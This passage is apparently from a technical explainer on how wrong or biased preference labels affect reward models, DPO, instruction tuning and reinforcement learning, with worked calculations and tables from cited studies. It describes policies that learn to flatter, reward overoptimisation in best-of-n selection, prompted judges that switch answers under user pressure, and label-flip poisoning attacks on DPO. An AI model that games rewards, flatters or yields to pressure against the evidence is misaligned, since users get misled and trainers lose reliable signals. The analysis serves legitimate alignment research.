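The better response keeps the higher reward in every row, as it does at any noise rate below 0.5. But the largest reward differences shrink the most. No response can win more than 80% of the recorded comparisons, so the fitted difference can't exceed log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, however bad the worse response is.

The table treats each pair separately, but a reward model's rewards must be consistent across pairs. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, so the rewards for A and C are 4.39 apart. After the flips, the recorded preferences imply gaps of 1.05 between A and B, 1.05 between B and C, and 1.34 between A and C. No three rewards can produce all of these gaps. If the three pairs are equally common, the best fit puts neighbouring responses only 0.82 apart.

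*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery* (2026) estimates the flip rate ε from the comparisons themselves, which works only if ε is below one half. Reversing every reward and replacing ε with 1 − ε gives the same probabilities, so the data can't show whether the judges are mostly right or mostly wrong. The estimate also has to come from comparisons the model did not train on. On training data it is too low, probably because the model has fitted some of the flips.

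### Near-ties, different tastes and shared biases

Recorded choices can look noisy because of random flips, but also because the two responses are often about equally good. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a user asks for help with a running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user likes, and the other asks what kind of programme the user wants. Reversing the label on such a pair does no harm on average, because a preference probability of 0.5 stays at 0.5.

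*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates less careful judges by dividing all reward differences by a "temperature". A temperature of 2 lowers judges' accuracy to 75% on pairs they would otherwise get right 90% of the time. These judges mostly make mistakes on close pairs. At a reward difference of 6, they still choose the better response 95% of the time, whereas random flips at ε = 0.2 would lower their accuracy to 80%.

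Choices between responses with similar rewards can make a preference dataset look much worse than it is. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 simulated labels from the Bradley-Terry model, which often picks the lower-reward response when the two rewards are close. As a result, 33.6% of the labels differed from those of a judge who always picks the higher reward. The scaling trend found with noiseless labels persisted, although the fit was slightly looser.

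Judges can also have different tastes. Suppose 70% of judges prefer short answers and 30% prefer long ones, and each judge picks the preferred length with probability 0.9. Across all judges, the short answer wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66% of the time. Randomly flipping 30% of the labels (ε = 0.3) would give the same 66% if every judge preferred short answers. A developer who mistook the disagreement for noise and corrected for it would make the reward model score short answers even higher relative to long ones, and would remove the minority's remaining influence. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the related point that a single reward model averages over conflicting preferences and so leans towards the majority.

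Shared biases are harder to notice because judges who share them agree. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives two examples, a labeller who prefers a longer response because it seems more helpful and one who rewards confidence in a wrong answer. Suppose a short correct answer deserves a reward 1.0 higher than a long wrong one, but every judge adds 1.5 to the long answer for its length. The wrong answer then wins σ(0.5) ≈ 62% of the comparisons. This error is systematic, so collecting more comparisons doesn't average it out.

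*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* reports that reward models do learn such biases, often giving more weight to length or agreement with the user and less to factual correctness. It proposes an adjusted Bradley-Terry model that accounts for how well each annotator is likely to judge a given question. In a test with unreliable annotators, the adjustment increased the weight given to features such as factual accuracy. To use it, a developer needs to know in advance where annotators are unreliable.

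### How often judges agree

Wang and colleagues cite two early measurements of agreement on preference labels. Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers on about 63% of pairs, and OpenAI's labellers agreed with each other on 72.6%. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 crowd workers to judge pairs from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public collection of choices between assistant responses. The workers agreed with the recorded labels on only 56.1% of pairs.

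If every pair had one correct answer and two judges made independent mistakes at rate ε, they would agree on 1 − 2ε(1 − ε) of the pairs. Agreement of 72.6% would then mean ε = 0.16, 63% would mean 0.25, and 56.1% would mean 0.33. But we can't treat these values as error rates, because judges who always recorded their true preference would also agree on 72.6% of pairs if one response in each pair had a 0.84 probability of being preferred. Near-ties and different tastes make the estimates too high, and shared biases make them too low.

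Annotators may not notice when someone else reverses their choice. After some choices, Wu showed each annotator the response they had rejected, presented it as the one they preferred and asked them to justify it. They objected in only 9% of 200 trials. Asking annotators to explain their choices is therefore a poor way to catch software that swaps the two responses by mistake. Wu also reports that a scoring bug in the widely used UltraFeedback dataset changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples, and that it took months before someone found it by hand.

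### Reward models trained on reversed labels

In 2024, Wang and colleagues looked for reversed labels in HH-RLHF by training ten reward models on the same pairs in different orders. They then averaged the ten models' rewards for each response. In about a quarter of the training pairs, the rejected response had the higher average reward, even though the models had trained on the opposite label.

They checked this measure against GPT-4's choices on validation pairs. GPT-4's choice matched the recorded label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest average difference, 54.4% of those with a difference near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. They then sorted the training data by average difference and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. The models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing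 the labels in the two lowest tenths made them useful for training.

These results are good evidence that many of the lowest pairs have reversed labels. But they can't reveal a bias that GPT-4 and the ten reward models share, because all of them would then agree with the biased label.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reversed labels at random and found that reward models' accuracy hardly changed until 30% to 40% of the labels were wrong. As noise increased, the predicted probability for the winning response moved towards 0.5, which matches the Bradley-Terry calculation.

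Wu repeated this kind of experiment with two models, DeBERTa-v3-base (86 million parameters) and Gemma-2-2B (2 billion). He trained them on HH-RLHF with 0% to 50% of the labels reversed, using five random seeds for the first model and three for the second. At 10% noise, accuracy fell by only 0.9 points, and DeBERTa stayed above 61% up to 30% noise. The average reward difference between chosen and rejected responses fell much sooner, halving at 16.3% noise for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. In the Bradley-Terry calculation, the difference would halve at about 19% noise for a true preference of 0.9 and at 25% for near-ties. DeBERTa's measured value is below both figures, and Gemma's is above both.

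A developer who checks only accuracy could therefore miss a large loss of signal. In Wu's experiment, noise also made the reward models rely more on length. The correlation between reward and length rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 when half of them were reversed.

Errors on particular kinds of pairs can do more harm than random ones. Wu reversed 30% of the labels in two other ways. Reversing the pairs with the largest reward differences left the reward signal largely intact, but reversing those with the smallest nearly destroyed it. In the second case, DeBERTa changed its preference on 40% of pairs, close to the 44% it changed when half of all labels were reversed at random. Flips on near-ties can still be harmless when they are random, because they reverse some close pairs and leave others. Wu reversed all of the closest pairs, so the labels consistently contradicted whatever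 weak preference was there.

Some consistent errors have little effect on a reward model's accuracy. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) trained reward models on graded ratings instead of simple choices. On RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, average accuracy was 0.843 without added noise and 0.804 with 25% random errors. With systematic shifts in the ratings, average accuracy stayed between 0.808 and 0.846. If all judges overstate how much better a response is, they still rank it first, and RewardBench measures the ranking.

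### Direct preference optimisation

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use a reward model to train a second model, the policy, which writes the responses. They reward the policy for high-scoring responses and penalise it for moving away from a reference model, usually its own starting point. A number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy under these terms is

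π(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where π(y) is the probability of writing response y, π_ref(y) is the reference model's probability, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1 for each request.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this formula backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(y) = β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z

Both responses in a pair answer the same request, so Z cancels when we subtract their rewards. Developers can then put the difference straight into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy on the preference pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO is therefore also fine-tuning with a classification loss, and it shrinks in the same way under random flips. With β = 0.1, a reward difference of 2.20 raises the odds of the better response over the worse one by a factor of about 3.5 billion, and a difference of 1.05 raises them by about 35,000. (Such factors are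 less extreme than they sound, because a response's probability is a product over all its words.)

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, corrected the loss so that random flips cancel on average. Write L(w,l) for the ordinary loss when the label says that w beat l, and L(l,w) for the loss with the opposite label. We look for weights a and b such that a × L(recorded order) + b × L(opposite order) has the right average. If w is the true winner, the recorded order is right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε, so the average is

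[(1 − ε)a + εb] L(w,l) + [εa + (1 − ε)b] L(l,w)

The first bracket has to equal 1 and the second 0. This gives a = (1 − ε)/(1 − 2ε) and b = −ε/(1 − 2ε), so the corrected loss for a recorded pair is

((1 − ε)L(w,l) − εL(l,w)) / (1 − 2ε)

At ε = 0.2, the weights are 1.33 and −0.33. If the policy gives the true winner a probability of 0.9, the loss is −0.63 for a correct label and 3.04 for a flipped one. Their weighted average, 0.8 × (−0.63) + 0.2 × 3.04, is about 0.105, which is the ordinary loss with a correct label.

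The correction removes the bias, but uncertainty remains. Under simplifying assumptions, Chowdhury and colleagues show that robust DPO needs roughly 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs as DPO with correct labels. This is the same factor as in the earlier rule of thumb.

An older remedy, label smoothing, adds the two losses with weights 1 − ε and ε instead of subtracting one from the other. It makes the policy more conservative but can't restore the original reward differences. With unlimited data, it would shrink the fitted difference of 1.05 further, to 0.59. Smoothing helps by limiting how closely the model fits individual labels.

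Chowdhury and colleagues tested all three losses on film reviews. A language model completed the openings of IMDB reviews, a sentiment classifier served as the true reward, and 10,000 pairs formed the training set. They reversed 40% of the labels at random and trained policies both with DPO and with a reward model followed by reinforcement learning. A higher average reward, up to 1, is better:

| Loss and labels | DPO | Reward model, then reinforcement learning |
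|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss, correct labels | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Ordinary loss, 40% flipped | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Label smoothing, 40% flipped | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Corrected loss, 40% flipped | 0.99 | 0.94 |

The experiment suits the correction unusually well because every pair had the same chance of a flip, known to the researchers, and they had removed close pairs from the data.

Developers have to guess ε, and guessing too high is risky. Suppose the true rate is 0.1 and the developer enters 0.2. A true preference probability of 0.9 then appears as 0.82 in the data, and the correction converts it to (0.82 − 0.2)/0.6 = 1.03. No probability can exceed 1, so the loss keeps falling as the reward difference grows without limit. Even with the right ε, a flexible policy can keep lowering the loss on pairs it has memorised, because the negative term keeps falling as the reward difference grows, so limits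 on training length matter too.

### Flip-rate experiments with DPO

Existing preference datasets already contain label errors. *RLTHF* (2025) reversed the labels that a model disagreed with, which were 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in TL;DR, a collection of summaries. DPO's win rate against the starting model (the share of comparisons in which an evaluator prefers its response) rose from 51.0% to 55.7% on HH-RLHF and from 59.4% to 60.2% on TL;DR. If an experiment flips 10% of the labels in such data, reporting the noise rate as ε = 0.1 therefore understates it.

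Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CompassDPO*, added random flips to PKU-SafeRLHF, in which judges chose the safer of two responses. They trained Pythia-2.8B on about 27,000 pairs and compared six methods. The table shows four of them, with the win rate as judged by GPT-4.1 mini and, in brackets, the share of unsafe responses according to a safety classifier:

| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% |
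|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 44.2 (57.1) | 45.1 (60.8) | 43.2 (66.3) | 41.8 (69.1) |
| Robust DPO | 46.5 (57.8) | 46.3 (59.0) | 44.1 (60.9) | 43.0 (65.7) |
| Dr.DPO | 57.4 (17.0) | 56.6 (19.9) | 54.8 (24.6) | 52.9 (32.0) |
| CompassDPO | 59.9 (13.0) | 58.2 (17.0) | 56.5 (18.9) | 55.1 (22.1) |

Liu and colleagues describe ordinary DPO as highly sensitive to flipped labels. Its share of unsafe responses rose by 12 points, which supports this description, but its win rate fell by only 2.4 points, compared with 4.8 for CompassDPO. The small drop in win rate is another floor effect. The untrained model already had a win rate of 40.2%, so DPO had gained very little from correct labels and had little gain to lose. For a developer with data like these, choosing a better loss matters far more than removing the flipped labels, since CompassDPO with 30% of its labels flipped was much safer than DPO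 with none flipped.

CompassDPO limits the influence of individual pairs. After a first phase of training, it partly reverses the loss for a few pairs whose labels strongly contradict what the policy has learned, and reduces the largest losses in each batch. Liu and colleagues also found that during ordinary DPO training, a small share of the pairs contributed more and more of the gradient. The earlier calculation predicts this pattern for wrong labels late in fine-tuning, but hard pairs with correct labels also have large gradients.

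*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) measured win rates against a policy trained with DPO on correct labels, so 50% means no loss. DPO won 45.9% of the time when 10% of the labels were flipped at random, and 34.5% when 30% were. A version that weights pairs by the policy's own reward differences won 53.4% and 55.1% at the same noise levels. It can beat training on correct labels because the weighting also changes how the policy learns from correctly labeled pairs.

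Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, made the flips depend on content. They set up a noise model that computes a flip probability from the length of the responses, how predictable their text is and how far apart their rewards are. It reversed every pair whose probability exceeded 0.8. They trained Pythia-1B for one epoch and measured how often it ranked the pairs in a clean test set correctly. On HH_Golden, a dataset with large differences between chosen and rejected responses, the results were:

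| Method | 0% flipped | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 98.9 | 93.5 | 83.5 | 73.3 | 58.6 |
| Robust DPO | 96.8 | 96.7 | 87.8 | 73.7 | 56.8 |
| FA-DPO | 99.6 | 99.2 | 98.1 | 99.0 | 98.8 |

DPO's accuracy stayed close to the share of unflipped labels (90%, 80%, 70% and 60%). A model that learned the flipping rule perfectly would score exactly this share, just as the classifier that took irony literally scored 80%. Training lasted only one epoch, so memorisation of individual pairs is a less likely explanation. Robust DPO did no better at high noise rates, because it assumes the same ε for every pair.

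Xu and colleagues' method, FA-DPO, replaces the single ε with a flip probability for each pair, estimated during training from features of the two responses. On this dataset, it removed almost all the damage. But the researchers generated the flips with a logistic model based partly on length and estimated them with another based on length, so the method's assumptions about the noise were close to correct. Judges' real biases might depend on features that no one thought to include. The recorded labels alone also aren't enough to determine whether people choose long answers by mistake or because they like them.

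Noise affected the policy's own responses less consistently. On HH_Golden, DPO's win rate against its starting model fell from 87.0% to 34.1% with 10% of the labels flipped. On UltraFeedback, the win rate rose from 60.1% at 10% noise to 64.4% at 40%, although ranking accuracy fell from 61.8% to 51.9%. Larger models lost accuracy too. With DPO, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 73.9% at 20% noise to 65.0% at 40%, but with FA-DPO it stayed at about 78.8%.

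An attacker could choose which preference labels to flip so as to do the most damage. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, prove that this damage can be bounded by limiting how much the most influential preference pairs affect training. The limit also biases training when all labels are correct, and the proof covers only a simplified class of policies.

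### Prompted judges

A developer can also get judgements without training a reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how to prompt a language model with a request, two responses and instructions for judging them. In one well-known prompt, the instructions are to consider qualities such as accuracy and relevance and to ignore the length and order of the responses. Because this method doesn't use labelled preference pairs, wrong labels can't affect the judgements.

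If a company wants the judge to follow its own customers' preferences, it can put some preference pairs in the prompt or ask a language model to infer a rubric (a list of criteria) from them. Limited searches up to October 2026 found no published experiment that varies the flip rate for both such a judge and a reward model trained on the same noisy pairs to test whether the judge loses less accuracy. The searches did not cover work on inferred rubrics.

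The closest evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied reward models whose prompts include a user's earlier choices. They reversed the labels of those choices and left the texts unchanged. On average, 85.95% of the previously correct predictions stayed the same, even though the reversed labels indicated the opposite preferences.

The models did use the examples, since adding them raised training accuracy on one dataset from 48% to 97% with a Qwen model and from 50% to almost 100% with a Llama model. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models used cues in the texts, such as which questions a user had asked, and made little use of which response the user chose. Such a model is robust to wrong labels because it makes little use of any labels, including correct ones. The researchers' own method turns each pair into a small change in the model's weights, and it was up to 5.85 points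 more accurate than the best competing methods.

This result resembles the asymmetry in classification, but it doesn't show that the same asymmetry holds for ordinary prompted judges. Developers had trained these reward models to read preference pairs in context, and the experiment reversed labels without testing a range of noise rates.

Based on the earlier arguments about demonstrations and prompt search, we expect a prompted judge or an inferred rubric to tolerate randomly flipped labels when the preferences are familiar, such as a preference for accurate answers. If customers have unusual preferences, a reward model trained on thousands of noisy pairs may do better. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that a reward model with enough data from the right domain can be more accurate than an off-the-shelf judge and cheaper to run.

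Shared biases remove much of the advantage. If most customers choose the longer response, an inferred rubric will probably reward length. The judge may have the same bias even without seeing any pairs, since developers have often trained such models on human preferences. It can also have biases of its own. Judges tend to favour a response because of its position, so *Interaction-as-a-Judge* runs every comparison twice, with the responses in opposite orders.

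Wu's tests suggest that prompted judges can accept a wrong label under social pressure. Wu asked fifteen models to choose a response, then told them, without pressure, that they had chosen the other one. Nine accepted the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases. But when Wu named their choice correctly and pressed them to change it, the median rate of switching was 91.4% across the thirteen models with usable results. Wu challenged the models' earlier choices rather than giving them noisy demonstrations, so the results don't show how the same judges would treat ten noisy preference pairs.

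### Optimising against the reward

A small bias in a reward model can become a large one in the policy. Suppose a flattering response gets 0.5 more reward than an equally good plain one, so that judges choose it 62% of the time, and the reference model flatters in 5% of its responses. With β = 0.1, the best policy's odds of flattering are exp(0.5/0.1), or about 148, times the reference model's, so it flatters in 89% of its responses. With a stronger penalty of β = 0.5, it would flatter in about 13%.

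Random flips, by contrast, shrink the reward differences, so the policy moves less far from the reference model, much as it would with a larger β. They can also make a bias relatively more important, because large differences shrink proportionally more than small ones. At ε = 0.2, a difference of 4.60 for a serious error falls to 1.35, while a difference of 0.5 for flattery falls to 0.30. The error then counts less than five times as much as the flattery, down from about nine times.

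Developers can improve responses without more training by generating several candidates and choosing the one with the highest reward. This tends to select a response whose reward is too high, and the overestimate can grow with the number of candidates. If quality and reward error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, only half of the apparent improvement is real on average.

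Wu tested this with 200 requests and up to 64 candidate responses for each. Reward models trained on noisy labels chose the responses, and a model trained on the original HH-RLHF labels scored the choices. The improvement measured by the scoring model shrank as the noise rate rose and disappeared at 50%. Yet the reward models' own scores rose with the number of candidates in every case, even for the model trained on random labels. Because the scoring model was trained on the original labels, this test can't detect errors in them.

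Reinforcement learning can become unstable for the same reason. In the 2024 experiments on HH-RLHF, Wang and colleagues trained policies without the penalty for moving away from the reference model. With ordinary reward models, the policies moved away faster and faster late in training, and the rate fluctuated widely. With reward models trained on data in which the researchers had reversed or smoothed doubtful labels, the policies moved away at a steady rate. In GPT-4 evaluations, these policies were also clearly better at handling harmful requests, with a smaller improvement on ordinary requests.

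## Instruction tuning on flawed responses

Instruction tuning is fine-tuning on requests paired with example responses. Developers use it to turn a model that continues text into one that answers people. Suppose a company wants an assistant for its customers and has 1,000 such pairs, with about 200 tokens (words or word fragments) in each response. In 200 of the responses, one token is false, such as the year a film came out.

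The loss for a response is the sum of the losses for its tokens:

L = −Σ_k log p(token k | request and earlier tokens)

Predicting each token is a classification problem with the whole vocabulary as its classes, so a false token affects training in the same way as a wrong label. If 20% of responses each contain one false token out of 200, the noise rate is 20% by response and 0.1% by token, but we can't predict the damage from either rate. The other 199 tokens of a flawed response may still be useful for training. However, one false token can also undermine later ones. If the first step of a calculation is wrong, the remaining steps can follow from it correctly and still lead to a wrong answer.

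Experimenters also can't flip a response to its opposite, because it doesn't have one. Two good answers to the same request may share few words, so nobody can write down a transition matrix for responses. A good answer in unusual words can have as high a loss as a false one, so high loss is a less reliable sign of an error than it is in classification.

### Kinds of flaw

A response can be wrong (a false claim or a failed solution), poorly written (clumsy or garbled language), or mismatched to the request (a good answer to a different question). Researchers create wrong responses by replacing correct answers with incorrect ones or by having a weaker model write the responses. They create poorly written responses with crude machine translation, and mismatched ones by shuffling responses among requests. Shuffling produces errors with no common pattern, while a weaker model tends to repeat its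 mistakes.

Flaws in the request matter much less than flaws in the response. Pang, Di and colleagues (2025) explain in *Token Cleaning* that instruction tuning normally ignores the loss on the request's tokens, so the model doesn't learn to write them. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* tested flawed requests by adding typing errors to about 10% of the words in some inputs, or grammatical errors at a rate of about 15%. With 40% of the examples altered, Llama-2's F1 score in question answering was 83.7 with typing errors and 86.5 with grammatical errors, compared with 85.7 for clean data. Wrong answers in 40% of the examples lowered it to 73.9.

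### Translation from a few examples

In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B on 32 pairs of sentences. The model then translated in 11 directions (counting English to German and German to English separately) at least about as well as three general instruction-tuned models. Increasing the number of pairs to 1,024 raised its average score on COMET, a 0-to-100 measure of translation quality, by 2 points, and increasing it to about 75,000 added another 0.5. Llama-2 had evidently learned to translate in pretraining and needed the pairs mainly to recognise the task.

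We might expect such a model to tolerate flawed examples, just as a prompted model tolerates wrong labels when it can already do the task. Zhu and colleagues tested this by replacing all the sentences on one side of the training pairs with machine translations. They translated whole sentences in one version and individual words, joined together, in the other.

The word-by-word targets reduced translation quality the most. After training on 1,024 English sentences with word-by-word German translations, Llama-2 translated literally in other directions too. It turned a German sentence into "The find I honestly said very annoying", while the model trained on clean data wrote "I find that really annoying". Quality sometimes dropped visibly after only 32 examples. As with other systematic errors, more data didn't help. Models trained on 1,024 flawed pairs had BLEU scores about the same as those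 trained on 32, or worse.

The damage was smaller when the word-by-word targets were in Hausa, which makes up a tiny share of Llama-2's pretraining data. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model had learned too little Hausa to detect the defects and reproduce them. Flaws in the source text also did much less harm, and they often improved the results when the model translated out of English.

Models seem to tolerate random flaws more easily than systematic ones. In the earlier experiment, Llama-2's translations hardly got worse when 40% of the targets were unrelated French sentences, which have no common pattern. The flaws in Zhu and colleagues' training data followed a simple rule, but they also affected every pair, so the higher noise rate could explain part of the difference.

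### The same wrong answers in context

Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RobustFT*, allow a comparison of fine-tuning and prompting with the same model, Llama-3.1 8B. They fine-tuned it with LoRA for two epochs on question-answer pairs with 30%, 50% or 70% noise. In a second method, which they call SelfRAG, they left the weights alone and added training examples to the prompt for each test question. The five datasets cover exam questions (MMLU), school science (ARC), biomedical questions (PubMedQA), reading passages with numbers (Drop) and sentiment in financial news (FPB):

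| Dataset | No examples | Fine-tuned, 30% / 50% / 70% noise | In context, 30% / 50% / 70% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 59.5 / 47.5 / 37.3 | 65.3 / 65.4 / 64.1 |
| ARC | 82.7 | 70.7 / 61.7 / 47.5 | 83.1 / 82.7 / 82.0 |
| PubMedQA | 72.0 | 66.4 / 36.7 / 32.8 | 63.2 / 60.2 / 57.0 |
| Drop | 87.2 | 85.3 / 78.6 / 66.4 | 86.5 / 85.5 / 83.1 |
| FPB | 75.5 | 79.7 / 58.4 / 34.9 | 83.8 / 76.2 / 68.2 |

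As noise rises from 30% to 50%, the fine-tuned model loses 15.7 points on average and the prompted one loses 2.4. The fine-tuned model loses more on all five datasets. Neither method starts close to chance, a problem that was the main weakness of Wang and colleagues' comparison.

On four of the datasets, however, the examples in the prompt raised the score by less than half a point or lowered it, so errors in them could do little harm. FPB is the best test because the examples raised the score there by 8.3 points at 30% noise. Between 30% and 50% noise, the prompted model lost 7.6 points on FPB and the fine-tuned model lost 21.3. The asymmetry remains when a model uses its examples, but it is smaller than the MMLU and ARC results suggest. The comparison starts at 30% noise, so it doesn't show losses relative to clean data. Most of the answers are also short, which makes the tasks closer to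 classification than to writing an assistant's long responses.

Fine-tuning with 70% noise also erased most of the differences in MMLU scores between models. Llama-3.2 3B, Llama-3.1 8B and Gemma-2 9B scored between 54.9 and 70.3 before fine-tuning and between 37 and 41 afterward, so the better models lost more.

Luo and colleagues designed RobustFT to repair the data before training. The model answers each training question twice, once directly and once with step-by-step reasoning, and a checker compares both answers with the recorded one. If they disagree, the model answers again with similar, apparently reliable examples in its prompt. A reviewer then combines this answer with the earlier step-by-step answer. RobustFT keeps the half of the repaired examples on which the model was most confident.

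With 50% noise, fine-tuning on the repaired data raised the model's scores by 1.3 to 5.0 points on the five datasets. Its MMLU score fell only from 68.2 at 30% noise to 67.6 at 70%. But the method depends on the model's own knowledge, so if the model makes the same mistake as the recorded answer, the checker keeps the error because the two agree.

In Zhu and colleagues' translation experiment, examples in a different translation direction from the request harmed in-context learning much more than fine-tuning. Llama-2 scored 75.0 on COMET for German to English when prompted with three correct German-to-English demonstrations. The score fell to 54.8 with three correct Chinese-to-English demonstrations and to 44.4 with three correct English-to-German ones. After fine-tuning on 1,024 Chinese-to-English pairs, the model translated into English from every language tested with at least 98.6% of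 the score it reached after training in all directions.

These demonstrations were mismatched rather than wrong, and the two methods used very different numbers of examples. Fine-tuning also caused problems, since a model trained only to translate into English was much worse at translating out of English and often repeated the source sentence. Still, the flawed examples clearly hurt prompting more in this case. Three demonstrations probably don't make clear whether the task is to translate in general or to write in a particular language.

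### Cleaning responses token by token

If only part of a response is useful, developers can leave the rest out of the loss. Pang and colleagues treat this as a label noise problem. Each token has a hidden label for whether the model should train on it, and ordinary instruction tuning labels every response token "yes", including those that should be "no". The mislabeled tokens are therefore mostly uninformative text, such as stock phrases the model already knows, rather than false claims.

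To find the useful tokens, they compare a base model with a better reference model:

score = loss under the base model − loss under the reference model

Training then uses only the highest-scoring tokens, a fixed percentage of those in the whole dataset. If the base model gives the word "the" a probability of 0.90 and the reference model gives it 0.92, its score is log(0.92/0.90) = 0.02, so training drops it. A technical term whose probability rises from 0.01 to 0.10 scores 2.3 and is kept.

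The reference model can stay fixed or improve in stages. In the staged version, Pang and colleagues train it on one part of the data, use it to clean the next part, train it further on the cleaned data, and repeat. They conclude that a fixed reference model gives steady but limited gains, while the staged version can achieve more but needs careful handling. They report that cleaning the data consistently improved performance on later tasks.

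They also derive a bound on the error after training on all M tokens. With probability at least 1 − δ, it is at most

η + √(2 log(4/δ) / M)

where η is the share of tokens with the wrong hidden label. For the company's 200,000 tokens and δ = 0.05, the second term is 0.66 percentage points. Throwing away half the tokens raises it only to 0.94, so cleaning improves the bound if it lowers η by more than about 0.3 points. The bound treats tokens as independent, which tokens in a sentence are not, and it only limits the worst case.

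Whether token cleaning removes factual errors, such as the company's false years, depends on what the reference model has learned. If it has trained on similar false claims, the probability of a false year may rise from 0.01 to 0.10, as with the technical term, and the year would stay in the training data. A reference model trained on the correct year might instead give the false one a probability of 0.001. The score would then be −2.3, and token cleaning would remove the false year.

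### Better responses or more preferences

Developers often follow instruction tuning with training on preference pairs, which should in principle correct what the model learned from flawed responses. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) tested whether this works when both the responses and the preferences are unreliable.

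Ye and colleagues trained a small model on half of a dataset's correct responses and had it write responses for the other half. They also trained a small model to choose the better of two responses. A larger model then learned from these responses and choices. The tasks were school maths problems, database queries, and following instructions while refusing unsafe ones. Ye and colleagues describe the resulting errors as systematic because they come from failures of reasoning rather than random slips.

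After instruction tuning, the larger model gave better responses than the ones it had learned from, another case of weak-to-strong generalisation. But it did much worse than the same model trained on correct responses. DPO on the preference pairs brought little or no further improvement.

An alternative, iterative label refinement, uses the preferences to repair the responses. It splits the dataset in two and trains a model on each half. Each model then writes new responses for the half it hasn't seen, because on its own half it might repeat memorised mistakes. The small model compares each new response with the existing one, and the new responses it prefers most confidently replace up to 15% of the dataset. A fresh copy of the original model then trains on the improved data, and the process repeats.

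The table shows accuracy on the maths problems over four rounds, with Gemma 2B supervising Mistral 7B:

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| Robust DPO | 35.7 | 34.9 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |

Refinement led by only 0.6 points after the first round and by 3.8 after the fourth. Robust DPO did no better than ordinary DPO, as we would expect, since the robust version corrects for random flips and these errors were systematic.

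Ye and colleagues trace DPO's failure to the penalty β, which keeps the model close to its starting point. When preferences came from a perfect judge, a weak penalty worked best because the model had many errors to unlearn. When preferences were unreliable, a weak penalty let the model learn the judge's mistakes, so only a strong penalty helped, but it also preserved the errors from instruction tuning. Refinement avoids this conflict because each round starts again from the original model, but it needs the small model's comparisons of responses. When the researchers replaced the same share of responses without these comparisons, performance fell on all the tasks.

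Ye and colleagues repeated the test with people. Online workers had one to two minutes to answer each of 1,000 requests and up to a minute to compare two responses. One worker explained "random forest", a machine learning method, as a forest missing from maps, and another later replaced this with the model's correct explanation. Refinement again did better than DPO, which improved quickly and then stalled when its penalty was weak. The workers' comparisons seem to have been fairly reliable, so this tests flawed responses more than flawed preferences. The study did not include reinforcement learning with a separate reward model, which might behave differently from DPO.

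### Wrong answers in reinforcement learning

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts each problem several times, and a program compares each final answer with the recorded answer. Attempts that match get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. Training then raises or lowers the probability of each attempt according to its advantage, which is its reward minus the average reward for all attempts at that problem, divided by the standard deviation of those rewards.

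Suppose the correct answer to a problem is 12, and in eight attempts the model answers 12 five times, 15 twice and 9 once. If the recorded answer is 47, all eight rewards are 0, so the advantages are also 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. If the recorded answer is 15, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The two attempts that answered 15 get an advantage of 1.73, and the other six, including the five correct ones, get −0.58.

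*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) calls the first kind of error inactive and the second active. The distinction doesn't exist in instruction tuning, where the wrong text is itself the target. Training on a wrong answer with probability p pulls on that answer's score with a strength of 1 − p, so the model changes most when the answer is least probable. In reinforcement learning with many attempts per problem, the average pull is √(p(1 − p)), so a wrong reward does most harm when it reinforces a mistake the model already tends to make. For an answer with a probability of 0.01, the pull is 0.99 in instruction tuning and 0.10 in reinforcement learning. For one with a probability of 0.0001, it is almost 1 in instruction tuning and 0.01 in reinforcement learning.

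Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 maths problems. For inactive noise, they replaced recorded answers with text the model was unlikely to produce. For active noise, they replaced them during training with wrong answers the model had just given. The table shows average scores on six maths benchmarks and on three tests of science and general knowledge:

| Wrong answers | Maths, inactive | Maths, active | Other subjects, inactive | Other subjects, active |
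|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 | 58.0 | 52.6 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 | 57.2 | 49.1 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 | 54.7 | 46.7 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 | 51.8 | 25.8 |

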